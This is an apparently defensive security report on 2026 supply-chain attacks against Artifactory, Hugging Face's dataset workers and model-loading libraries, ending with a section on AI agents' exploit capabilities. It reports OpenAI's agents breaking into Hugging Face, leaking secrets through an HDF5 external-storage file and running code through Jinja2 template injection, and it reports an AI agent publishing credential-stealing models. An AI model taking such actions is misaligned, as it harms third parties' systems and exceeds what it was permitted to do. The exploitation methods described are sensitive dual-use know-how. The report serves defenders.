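An attacker with administrator rights may not need any of these parsing flaws. Customers can add functions to Artifactory by writing plugins in the Groovy scripting language, for example to enforce their own rules about uploads. Plugins run inside Artifactory, so anyone who can install one can run commands with the rights of the Artifactory process.

OpenAI's agents exploited the refresh function, then downloaded a plugin to the server less than three hours after getting the administrator token. The first confirmed use of a plugin to run code came on 29 June. Installing the plugin required no further vulnerability because the server was working as designed, so a company that investigates only known flaws could miss this step.

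In version 7.161.24, released on 5 September, JFrog turned off remote installation of plugins by default. Someone with access to the server's disk can still add them. The change blocks the easiest way for an attacker with a stolen administrator token to run commands on the server, though it somewhat inconveniences customers who deploy plugins remotely. Plugins already on the disk keep working after the upgrade, so an administrator who suspects an intrusion needs to look for any that the company did not install.

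Code execution and administrator rights can each lead to the other. In June the agents became administrators and then ran code, and on 13 July they did the reverse. A flaw that gives an attacker either one should usually be treated as giving both.

### How smaller flaws become a critical attack

JFrog released version 7.161.15 on 27 July, fixing nine flaws with CVE numbers, of which it rated five high and four medium. But it warned in the release notes that several vulnerabilities, "when chained together", could result in a critical attack if anonymous access was on. The notes do not identify the flaws in the chain. NCSC-NL (2026), the Dutch national cyber security centre, covered the unchecked scope, the weak refresh-token validation and a deserialization problem in one advisory, which at least encourages customers to consider them together.

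Many of the flaws require only a low-privileged user, so an attacker may not need to steal a password if the server treats every anonymous visitor as such a user. CVE-2026-65616 scores 8.8 on the assumption that the attacker has an ordinary login. A flaw with the same effects and no login requirement would score 9.8, which is critical. Anonymous visitors could also start a chain of exploits by reading from a proxy repository with an SSRF flaw, or by getting it to cache a malicious package.

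Keeping anonymous access off gave weaker protection than it appeared to on JFrog's older release lines, where CVE-2026-42018 could give a stranger an anonymous token regardless of the setting. JFrog did not publish that flaw until 12 August. JFrog said in its notice that anonymous access is off by default, so a customer who had left it off might have concluded that the July patches could wait. Waiting would have been risky on those older lines, though it is unclear whether an anonymous token would have been enough to start the July chain.

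### What the severity ratings leave out

Each severity score covers only one flaw, so no single entry in JFrog's July list shows the critical attack described in the release notes. A company that patches only critical flaws immediately could have postponed fixing all nine. The scores also depend on how hard it is to get the required account, which varies greatly between companies. At OpenAI, an ordinary login was no obstacle because many workloads received one automatically. The privilege needed to exploit the Nexus licence flaw is a much better barrier, unless an attacker can gain it through another flaw.

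JFrog has sometimes rated flaws with similar outcomes differently. In 2024 it gave a critical rating to CVE-2024-4142, a flaw in creating tokens that could let a low-privileged user become an administrator. It rated CVE-2026-65616, which had the same result, as high. The older advisory also warned that attackers could exploit the flaw where anonymous access was on, which may explain the difference. Of the 2026 flaws in JFrog's list, only CVE-2026-82329, the login bypass from late August, is rated critical. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) reports that CISA added this flaw to the KEV catalog on 2 September.

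Vulnerability records can also lag behind attacks. OpenCVE's copy of the record for CVE-2026-65616, dated 27 July, lists exploitation as "none". If this is the refresh-token flaw, OpenAI's agents had exploited it a month earlier. The entry may have fairly reflected what was public at the time, but a customer who relied on it would have underestimated the risk.

The release notes for 7.161.15 include at least five security fixes without CVE numbers. One of the flaws let a low-privileged user retrieve artifacts without permission, and another let a user gain elevated rights. JFrog may list some of these flaws elsewhere under a CVE. It labels several of the fixes "Critical", but it uses the same scale for ordinary bugs, including one that stopped some Nix packages from downloading, so these labels are not comparable with the ratings in its security advisories.

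## How model hubs are attacked through the files they process

The RubyGems flaw in Artifactory let an attacker run code because the server opened a package to read it. A model hub opens far more files, in more formats, and anyone with an account can upload them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through its dataset viewer, which turns uploaded datasets into tables people can browse. They used one file to read secrets from a worker machine and another to run commands on it.

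### From upload to preview

The viewer's workers automatically convert public datasets under 5 GB, and private ones if the owner has a paid plan, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation*. Because the hub opens the files to convert them, an attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to open them.

Uploaders often include a configuration that lists the files in each split (a part of the dataset, such as training or test). The server queues new jobs for each split, and a worker opens the files with Hugging Face's `datasets` library, which picks a reader for the file format. Once the output is in the cache, people can read it on the dataset's page or through the web interface that Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer* describes.

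The danger is greatest when a worker opens a file. In July 2026 the workers kept secrets and access tokens in environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, so the process that opened strangers' files also held the hub's credentials. The hub also publishes the output, so an attacker who can get a secret into the rows of a table needs no other way to get it out.

Weight conversion works similarly. For demonstrations, the hub deliberately runs the uploader's own program, so its safety depends on how well it isolates that program.

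### An HDF5 file with its contents elsewhere

HDF5 is a file format that scientists use heavily for large arrays of numbers. The numbers are normally in the file itself, but a feature called external raw storage lets the file hold only a description of the array and the path of another file that contains the numbers. This is useful if an instrument has already written its raw data to disk and nobody wants a second copy. Software that reads the HDF5 file follows the path and returns whatever it finds there.

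At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded an HDF5 file that pointed to the location where Linux lists a process's environment variables. Three minutes later, the agent requested the first rows of the dataset, and the worker returned its own environment variables, OpenAI reports. By 05:04, the agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials on their shared message board. They used the same method to read the worker's source code. The agents did all of this without running any foreign code on the worker.

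The worker should have refused any HDF5 file that refers to data stored outside it. The security company SecureLayer7 recommends restricting such references. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* suggests testing whether the service rejects a link to the system folder that the agents used. That test is sensible, but blocking only that folder would not be enough, because a worker can usually read sensitive files elsewhere.

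The HDF Group, which maintains the HDF5 format, denies that it was at fault. Its *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* points out that external raw storage has been a documented feature since version 1.0.0, and that the library can read only what the service running it can read. This is a fair defence, since a library can't determine which files a particular website needs to keep secret. Still, following any path in any file is a much better default for a researcher opening their own data than for a public website. If the feature is not a vulnerability, there may be no patched version to install and no CVE to alert other services that accept HDF5 files.

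The agents found another problem with HDF5 the same day. They used a different file to make a worker return a small piece of its memory that was not part of the dataset. This was an ordinary bug called a heap over-read, in which a program reads past the end of the memory it set aside for some data. Rejecting external storage would not necessarily have prevented it. OpenAI does not identify the faulty software, and the HDF Group's defence of external storage does not settle whether its library was responsible.

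### A template where a number should be

The agents gained code execution through a flaw in the handling of datasets spread over many files. The Python library fsspec can present pieces of such files as if they were in one folder. To do this, it reads a description that gives the address of each piece's source file and the piece's starting position and length. These descriptions can be long and repetitive, so fsspec allows templates in them. It expands the templates with Jinja2, a template engine that many websites use to generate pages.

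A Jinja2 template can contain expressions that look up an object's properties. In Python, a chain of these lookups can lead from a harmless object to a function that runs any code. The agents used such a chain, according to the news site Forkast. They put it in a field meant to hold a number, the starting position of a piece of data. The worker evaluated the text as a template, and the code ran. Jinja2 has a restricted mode that blocks many dangerous lookups, but the worker did not use it.

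OpenAI dates the first confirmed command to 16:07 UTC on 11 July, about eleven and a half hours after the first file read. An agent had already checked, without running a command, that an expression could trigger one. By then the agents had the worker's source code, which may have helped them find the flaw. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and used that access to move further into Hugging Face's systems.

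The simplest fix is to convert the field to a number and reject the file if the conversion fails. A hub could also refuse all templates in descriptions uploaded by strangers, although some legitimate descriptions would need to be much longer. Jinja2's restricted mode is a weaker protection because it has to block every dangerous lookup, and researchers have found ways around it. Hugging Face has closed both paths the agents used, but a service that combines the same libraries may still have them open.

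### Why a filter on remote addresses stopped neither flaw

Hugging Face had protected its workers against server-side request forgery with an allowlist in the `datasets` library that accepted only addresses on the hub. Before trying HDF5, the agents had tried to make a worker contact the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can collect its own credentials. The allowlist blocked these attempts, as the security company Elastic notes. Artifactory's package handlers could have benefited from a similar check.

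The malicious HDF5 file got past the allowlist because it was on the hub, an approved address. The HDF5 library then opened the second file through the operating system, so there was no web address to check. The template also arrived in an approved file, and evaluating it did not require a download.

Network defences were relevant to part of this attack, although Forkast concludes that they were "irrelevant". The allowlist was part of the `datasets` library, so it applied only to requests made through that library. Once the agents could run their own code on a worker, that code could contact other addresses directly. It collected temporary credentials from the metadata service, which the allowlist had protected earlier. A block in the network itself would have covered these requests too. It would not have stopped the original leak of the environment variables, because those came out through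 the viewer's normal web interface.

### Conflicting accounts of the entry

Hugging Face's first notice, dated 16 July, described two ways of running code on a worker: a "remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection. Eleven days later the company published a much more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists the HDF5 file read in place of the remote-code loader.

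The later version is more reliable. Hugging Face wrote it using logs it had recovered from the machine the agents used as a base, and OpenAI's investigation also found that the HDF5 file had exposed secrets without running commands. The first notice came out while Hugging Face was still assessing the damage.

The difference matters to anyone who runs a similar service, because refusing to run programs that publishers supply to load their data would not have stopped the HDF5 file. The term "remote-code loader" suggests such a program, so an administrator might conclude that refusing them is enough. Some commentary still reflects the early version. For example, trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* builds on the July 16 notice and treats the whole entry as remote code execution (RCE).

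Summaries of the later account also differ on where the attacker wrote the path. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places it in the dataset's configuration, while OpenAI and the HDF Group place it in the HDF5 file. The HDF5 file is more likely, because external raw storage is a feature of HDF5 files. A careful service would check both places.

### Earlier break-ins through uploaded models

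In February 2024 HiddenLayer demonstrated that a malicious PyTorch file uploaded to Hugging Face could run code in the company's own weight-conversion service when the service loaded it. The service held the access token for Hugging Face's bot, which proposed converted files to model owners. An attacker with this token could have proposed changes to any public model in the bot's name, and owners had good reason to trust the bot. The attacker could also have tampered with other people's models during conversion, or stolen the token of a user who submitted a private model.

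The conversion service was meant to spare users from opening unsafe files, but Hugging Face had to open them instead. Converting datasets to Parquet shifts risk to the hub in the same way. This is probably still worthwhile, because a hub can isolate a few conversion machines more easily than millions of users can protect their own. But the hub should treat those machines as likely targets and shouldn't give them a credential that works across the whole site.

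In April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published research on Hugging Face's shared inference service, which runs uploaded models so that visitors can try them. Its researchers uploaded a pickle-format model containing code that ran on Hugging Face's infrastructure when they used the model. They then queried the cloud's metadata service, took on the identity of the underlying machine and gained wider access to the cluster, which could have exposed other customers' models. They also found that code in a Space could reach a shared container image registry with too few write restrictions, so an attacker might have replaced other customers' images.

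Hugging Face fixed the problems that Wiz reported, and Wiz advised cloud users to stop containers from reaching the metadata service. Yet in July 2026 the agents collected a machine's credentials from a metadata service in much the same way. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked the service for containers across the whole cluster only after that intrusion. The company seems to have fixed the inference service in 2024 without applying the same protection to its dataset workers.

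Wiz found a related weakness in 2024 at Replicate, another site that runs models for its users. Its researchers used a malicious model to access a queue shared by several customers, where they could have read or altered other people's requests. The risk therefore came more from running strangers' models next to shared systems than from the choice of hub.

### A file name that leaks other files

A flaw published on 24 July 2026, while Hugging Face was still investigating the intrusion, resembles the HDF5 case more closely. Some datasets consist of a folder of images or sounds with a table listing the file names. The `datasets` library joined each name to the folder's path without checking it. This allowed path traversal, as in Artifactory's archive code, except that the library read files instead of writing them. A name could lead to any file the user could read.

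Lutra Security's *Datasets Path Traversal via Unsanitized file_name Metadata* (2026) lists the flaw, which affected versions up to 5.0.0, as CVE-2026-66007 with a score of 6.9. When a user saved the dataset or uploaded it to the hub, the library included the contents of the local file. Someone who downloaded a stranger's dataset, cleaned it up and republished it could publish their own passwords without noticing. The record does not indicate whether the hub's workers were also vulnerable. As with archives, the fix is to check each file's final location.

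### Data formats with features that act

The designers of dataset and model-weight formats added features that make the reading software take actions such as opening another file, evaluating an expression or rebuilding a program object, although people tend to think of these files as passive. The features are convenient for people who exchange files with colleagues they trust. A hub uses the same software on files from anyone, often without having chosen to support these features.

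This also makes the attacks hard to catch with malware scanning. The HDF5 file that exposed the worker's secrets was valid and contained no code, so a scan for malicious programs would have found nothing. The path in the file would have been harmless on a machine with no secrets at that location. A check has to be based on what each format can do and which of those features the hub wants to allow.

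A hub could allow very little for most previews, because showing 100 rows requires only the numbers and text in the uploaded file. But climate researchers use reference descriptions to work with huge archives without copying them, and a strict hub could not preview those datasets. Someone would also have to review the rules whenever a library added a format or feature. That is a real burden for a site that wants to accept almost everything, though it looks small compared with rebuilding several clusters.

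Strict rules about features would not prevent ordinary bugs like the heap over-read, which can occur even in a format that holds only numbers. A hub therefore also has to assume that attackers will take over a worker through some files, and keep valuable credentials away from its workers.

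## How a downloaded model can run code on the user's machine

Hugging Face can isolate the workers that open strangers' files, but many people load models on a machine that also holds their passwords, cloud credentials and source code. Any code in the model runs with the user's permissions. Such code can arrive in a pickle file, in a Python file from the publisher, or in a chat template, which formats conversations for the model. Each of these has a safeguard, but researchers have found ways to bypass some of the safeguards and have found programs that omitted others.

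### Why a pickle file is a program

When Python saves an object in pickle format, it writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. To load the file, Python follows them in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values with the newest on top. One instruction might add a number to the stack, and another might gather several values into a list. When Python reaches the stop instruction, the value on top is the finished object.

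Most of these instructions only handle data. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three types that can be dangerous: those that import a function or other object from a Python module, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. An ordinary model may need all three, for example to create a layer and restore its settings. An attacker can use the same instructions to import a function that runs operating-system commands and then call it.

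Python starts carrying out the file's instructions before checking that the whole file is valid, so malicious code can run even if loading ends in an error. Hive Security notes that this could happen with the two malicious models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face. The models were in an unusual archive format that PyTorch could not load normally.

Pickle remains common, although Safetensors avoids this problem. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of them. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads. Very few of these files are likely to be malicious, since Hugging Face's scan labelled only 21 of them unsafe. But users who regularly need pickle files get used to opening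 them.

Pickle's share of downloads may differ from its share of repositories. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study in which monthly downloads of pickle model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. A few old and popular models could account for much of that, and Qin and colleagues left out anything created before July 2025.

### The PyTorch setting that was not safe

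A loader can make pickle safer by allowing only the functions that models normally need and stopping if a file calls any other. PyTorch calls this mode weights-only loading. According to Hive Security, users had to turn it on before version 2.6, and it has normally been the default since then.

CVE-2025-32434, disclosed in April 2025, let a specially made model file run any code in PyTorch even with weights-only loading on. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and explains that the attack used a nearby code path that the setting did not control. The flaw affected even people who had followed the standard advice for opening pickle files. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0.

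Even a restricted loader that works correctly can refuse harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research tool that restricts what a pickle file can import, refused 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. Of the refused models, 36 were YOLO models, which detect objects in images. Some harmless models need a general-purpose Python function that would also be useful to an attacker, so no list of allowed imports can suit everyone. A user whose model won't load may turn the restriction off. Developers can write their own restricted loaders, but these are easy to get wrong. *PickleFuzzer* cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found insecure ones in 25% of the projects they studied.

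### Code that the publisher supplies

If Transformers does not include the code for a model's design, the publisher has to supply it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that every user would otherwise have to rewrite it.

The `trust_remote_code` setting permits such code and is off by default. If a model needs custom code, the loader stops and displays an error with instructions to inspect the code and turn the setting on. Once the setting is on, the code can do anything that the user's own programs can.

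Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. They counted any repository with a custom-code tag or certain standard file names, so the share that actually runs code on loading could be somewhat lower. The number of new repositories with custom code grew from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. About 64% were for generating text. Repositories with custom code are a small share of the total, but they include DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025, so many users have had a good reason to turn on the setting that allows such code to run.

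The main weakness of `trust_remote_code` is that it depends on users reading the code, and a user who wants to try a model may not read it. An attacker can copy a good model, add harmful code and present the result as an improved version. Siddiq and colleagues also warn about hijacked accounts and poisoned caches, which could put such code under a name the user already trusts.

Sometimes another program turns the setting on for the user. One script in InstructLab, an open-source tool for training models, always had it on, so a malicious model could run code on the machine of anyone who loaded it with that script. Hive Security lists this as CVE-2026-6859. The error was in InstructLab, as Transformers was working as designed. Tools like InstructLab should leave the setting off and let users approve individual repositories.

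### Three CVEs in diffusers

A library should never run a repository's code when `trust_remote_code` is off. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, sometimes ran such code anyway. Diffusers has about 7 million downloads a month.

Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. It first downloaded the repository and checked whether the configuration called for custom code. It then reread the configuration from disk, worked out which file to import and imported it. Only the first stage enforced the user's setting, so an attacker could bypass it by making the second stage find code that the first had missed.

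CVE-2026-44827, with a score of 8.8, let a repository run code on the user's machine through a file that the first-stage check did not look for. If the user had not asked for any custom code, the second stage turned the missing value into a file name and looked for a file with that name. A repository that contained such a file could still return a working model, so the user would probably notice nothing.

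CVE-2026-45804 was a race condition in Diffusers. The library requested a repository's configuration first and then the remaining files, and by default each request fetched the latest version. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could make the library check a harmless version and import a malicious one. The gap was about 0.3 seconds in tests, and the attack worked only if the user did not already have the files. An attacker could not reliably target a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could switch the files back and forth and catch a small share of downloaders, so the severity score of 7.5 seems reasonable.

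The third number, CVE-2026-44513, covers three variants that another researcher reported:

- If the model came from one repository and the custom code from another, the check searched only the first repository's list of files.
- If the model was in a local folder and the code came from the hub, diffusers skipped the download stage and the check with it.
- The same happened if the local folder itself contained custom components.

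OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) confirms that the code ran even if the user had explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to off.

Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all of these by moving the check to the point where the library imports custom code. Every route passes through that point, so the check applies to the same file that Python is about to run. Preventing server-side request forgery in Artifactory requires the same approach, with the check just before the server connects.

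None of the flaws was still a zero-day when Zaban and Shani published their report on 27 July 2026. They date the release of version 0.38.0 to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May. The public records came later. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) dates the entry for the timing flaw to 15 July, although Zaban and Shani give 20 May.

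They also found a similar timing problem in Transformers that affects people who have already turned on `trust_remote_code` for a repository they trust. If the owner had just changed the repository, the library sometimes recorded one version but fetched newer code. Transformers prints a warning when this happens but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, and users can avoid it by naming an exact revision of the code.

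### Configuration files that turned off the safeguard

The Transformers library copied every field in a model's configuration file onto an internal object, including fields meant only for the library's own use. Pluto Security found that one of these library-only fields could make Transformers download and run a stranger's Python package. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-4372.

The field selects the code for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. Transformers can fetch faster versions of this code, called kernels, from Hugging Face. If the field named a repository, the library downloaded the package there and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`. The developers had protected the public version of the field. They removed the internal version when saving a configuration but not when reading one, so an attacker could supply it in a configuration that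 the library read.

Transformers 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, ignores that field and a similar one in a downloaded configuration. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. The second change is the stronger protection, because it would still work if someone found another way to set the field. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden fields fails if it omits a dangerous one.

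Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over 27 weeks. This overstates the exposure, because the attack also needed an optional package called `kernels`, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period. The company says, fairly, that people with this package tend to run expensive GPU machines with valuable credentials, but the smaller number is still the better guide to how many installations were at risk. The sources differ on which versions are affected. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, while Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a change in version 4.56.0.

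The release notes mentioned a security fix in one line, with no severity or CVE number. The CVE appeared 81 days later, on 24 May. A company that upgraded only for published vulnerabilities would have had no reason to upgrade until then.

Researchers found two related flaws in Transformers the same year. In CVE-2026-5241, the loader for the LightGlue image-matching model read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration (GCVE, 2026). The model's publisher could therefore turn the setting on even if the user had turned it off. A loader should accept this setting only from the user.

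The other flaw is milder: Transformers saved one type of custom code to the user's disk before asking for permission to run it, and left the file there if the user refused. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists this as CVE-2026-80047. The library still asked before running the code, so an attacker would need a second mistake, such as a later load that used the saved copy. CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published the notice on 1 September. Until a patch is available, users can clear the folder where Transformers keeps downloaded code.

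### Chat templates inside weight files

A chat model learns from conversations in a specific layout, with markers showing where each message begins and who wrote it. The publisher supplies a chat template so that other programs can produce the same layout. These templates often use Jinja2, the template engine that OpenAI's agents exploited on Hugging Face's dataset workers.

GGUF, a popular format for running language models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Qin and colleagues class GGUF as a data format, along with Safetensors, because reading it does not rebuild program objects. That makes it much safer than pickle, but the program that loads the file still has to evaluate the template.

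Jinja2's restricted mode is the usual safeguard, and Transformers uses it for chat templates, according to trackr.live. The mode is imperfect, but the alternatives are worse for chat templates than for datasets. A dataset reader can require a field to contain a number, but a chat template needs loops and conditions to handle conversations of different lengths, so a loader can't reduce it to plain data without breaking many models.

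SGLang, an open-source server for running language models, did not use the restricted mode in its reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. If an operator loaded a malicious GGUF file, the file's template could run code on the server the next time anyone used that function, even with an ordinary request. CERT/CC published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026 after getting no response from SGLang's maintainers, and recommended using the restricted mode.

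The maintainers accepted a fix on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. The flaw was therefore public for at least nine days without an official fix. During that time, operators could protect themselves by loading only models they trusted, or reduce the risk by blocking access to the reranking function.

This type of mistake was already known. The Hacker News (2026) cites CVE-2024-34359 in llama_cpp_python, another package for running models, and CVE-2025-61620 in vLLM, a competing server. Each project has its own code for rendering templates, so fixing one does not fix the others. Artifactory's separate handlers for each package format caused the same problem within a single product.

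The SGLang flaw has a severity score of 9.8, higher than any of the diffusers flaws, but the difference probably reflects how the flaws were scored more than how dangerous they are. The diffusers scores count loading the model as an action by the victim, which lowers them to 8.8 even when the effects are the same. The SGLang score assumes that no user has to do anything, although an operator has to load the malicious model there too.

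### What an update can and cannot fix

| Flaw | Library | Safeguard | Why it failed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch | Weights-only loading | A neighbouring path escaped the restriction | 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | `trust_remote_code` | The check ran separately from the import | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | `trust_remote_code` | The kernel loader did not consult the setting | 5.3.0 |
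| CVE-2026-5760 | SGLang | Jinja2's restricted mode | The reranking function did not use it | 0.5.11 |

All the flaws in the table were errors in a loader. They were zero-days until the maintainers fixed them, and installing the listed version removes them. But no update protects someone who opens a malicious pickle file without restrictions or turns on `trust_remote_code` for a malicious repository, because the library is then working as designed.

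Attackers seem to have relied mostly on these ordinary features. trackr.live cites a study that monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets on Hugging Face and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent published credential-stealing models in November 2026, and that loading them with `trust_remote_code` on was one way to trigger the theft. An attacker has little need for a zero-day if enough users turn that setting on themselves. Neither Pluto Security nor Zaban and Shani report that anyone had exploited the flaws they found.

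Maintainers can also remove a risky feature. Hugging Face did this in July 2025, when version 4.0.0 of its `datasets` library dropped support for loading scripts. Removing custom code from models would be harder, because new model designs often depend on it.

### The fake privacy filter

A malicious model only helps an attacker if people download it. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in April 2026. A copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS, which a hurried user could mistake for OpenAI's.

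HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to the genuine documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

The script first printed fake training output so that it looked like a normal loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, which let the attackers change the command without editing the repository. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser passwords, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently.

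The attack required users to run the script themselves. It did not rely on a flaw in a loading library or on `trust_remote_code`. Just loading the model through Transformers would not have started the script, so that library's safeguards were irrelevant. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run a file from the repository on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it. Another account had uploaded six repositories on 24 April that contained a nearly identical script. Some had names suggesting they were versions of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, so the fake privacy filter was probably one of several attempts.

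### What 244,000 downloads show

The fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", though press accounts often led with the download figure. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits.

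HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads, so the number of real ones is unknown. A download count records requests for files, and one person can make thousands of requests with a simple program. An automated build system may also download the same model every time it runs. The count doesn't show how many people ran the script or used Windows. The number of victims could be a tiny fraction of 244,000.

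Pluto Security argues that even a clumsy attack can reach a quarter of a million downloads in a day, so a silent one would be far worse. The comparison is sound, since a silent attack needs less from the victim. But if the attackers produced most of the downloads themselves, the download count is poor evidence of how many people a malicious model can reach.

Inflated numbers still helped the attackers by putting the repository at the top of a list people use to find new models and making it look as if many others had already tried it. A user could have been more suspicious of a very new repository with so many downloads, or followed the link from OpenAI's own announcement.

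### Account names that someone else registers

A program usually identifies a model by the publisher's account name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account, its name can become available to anyone. An attacker who registers it can create a model under the old name, and programs that still refer to that name will download the attacker's version. This can happen even if the name is spelled correctly and has been in a program's code for years.

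Two security teams found this problem independently, according to Hive Security. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 called it "model namespace reuse" and demonstrated it on the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Its researchers took over abandoned names that the catalogues still used, and gained remote control of systems that ran the replacement models. Legit Security, which called the problem "AI Jacking", estimated that it could have affected tens of thousands of developers.

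The loader is again doing what its user asked, so updating the library would not help much. Users can instead specify the exact revision they want by its commit hash, which identifies one version of the repository. A new owner's repository will not contain that revision, so the download fails. Specifying a revision also prevents the timing attack on diffusers, because both requests then fetch the same version. This is less convenient because someone has to choose a new revision for each update. It also does not help if the chosen revision was malicious from the start, as it would have been for anyone who picked the fake privacy filter.

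## How AI agents find and exploit unknown flaws, and how well

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and decide what to try next. To attack software, it needs to be good at discovery, which means finding a flaw in the code, and exploitation, which means using the flaw to do something the software should prevent, such as reading a secret file or running a command. The best agents became much better at exploitation in 2026. They also found many unknown flaws, but it is less clear how much their skill at discovery improved, because companies were also spending far more on the search.

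### The working loop

The agent starts with the program's source code or, if the maker does not publish it, with readable code that a decompiler recovers from the finished program. It reads the parts that handle outside input and forms a hypothesis about a mistake, such as two functions interpreting the same path differently. It then writes a test, runs it on a copy of the software and reads the output. If nothing unusual happens, the agent revises the hypothesis or moves on. If the test works, it keeps the result and looks for other findings to combine with it.

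*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes one such attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers gave the agent a five-line input that crashed a debugging version of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers. In the normal version, the input caused only a harmless error. The agent worked out what triggered the flaw and varied the input until V8 read memory it should not have. It used this to read much more memory and eventually got V8 to run a program. The researchers had turned off several protections that real browsers have, and GPT-5.4 could no longer run code when they were on.

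Newer agents can work for much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts gave GPT-6 Astra a goal, source code, debugging tools and up to 64 subagents (helpers that the main agent can direct), but no ideas about where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several unknown flaws in a widely used browser to run code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that the browser build being tested lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted its exploit to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours through an unknown flaw in the kernel, the system's core.

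### What fuzzers already did

Programs were finding software flaws automatically long before language models existed. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects, and syzbot does the same for the Linux kernel. Fuzzers are very good at finding memory errors and don't need to understand the code.

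Someone still has to work out whether a crash is dangerous. Researchers had built tools that write exploits automatically, but according to Wang and colleagues, these often depended on strong assumptions, such as a particular type of flaw or a known memory layout. An AI agent can find the cause of a crash and try to build an exploit without those assumptions. It can also use a fuzzer, as a few agents did in the ExploitGym tests.

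Agents have a greater advantage with flaws that never cause a crash, which include most of the Artifactory flaws described earlier. A server that accepts a forged token responds normally, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes misses the flaw. To detect it, a tester has to know that the server should have refused the request, which a person or an agent can learn by reading the code.

### Why repositories suit this method

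A repository server handles many package formats, each with its own parsing code, so an agent that fails with one format can try the next. A mistake in one handler is also a good hint about where to look in the others. Attackers can study self-hosted products on their own machines, as NetSPI did with Artifactory. Testing an idea often takes a single request, and the reply shows whether it worked. An agent can therefore make many attempts on a private copy without the real target's owner noticing.

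No public benchmark measures attacks on repository servers. The nearest evidence on parsing comes from Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test with 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that surround its own systems. OpenAI reports that Astra broke five of 14 file-format parsers, one of three egress proxies (servers that control outgoing connections) and four of five runtimes (programs that run other code). The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke only one target, a runtime. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Three proxies are too few to estimate a success rate, but the parser result is worrying for model hubs because they constantly open files from strangers.

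Keeping source code private also protects a product less than it used to. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source, using 262 files built from 19 privately written programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 88.0% in a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Early results

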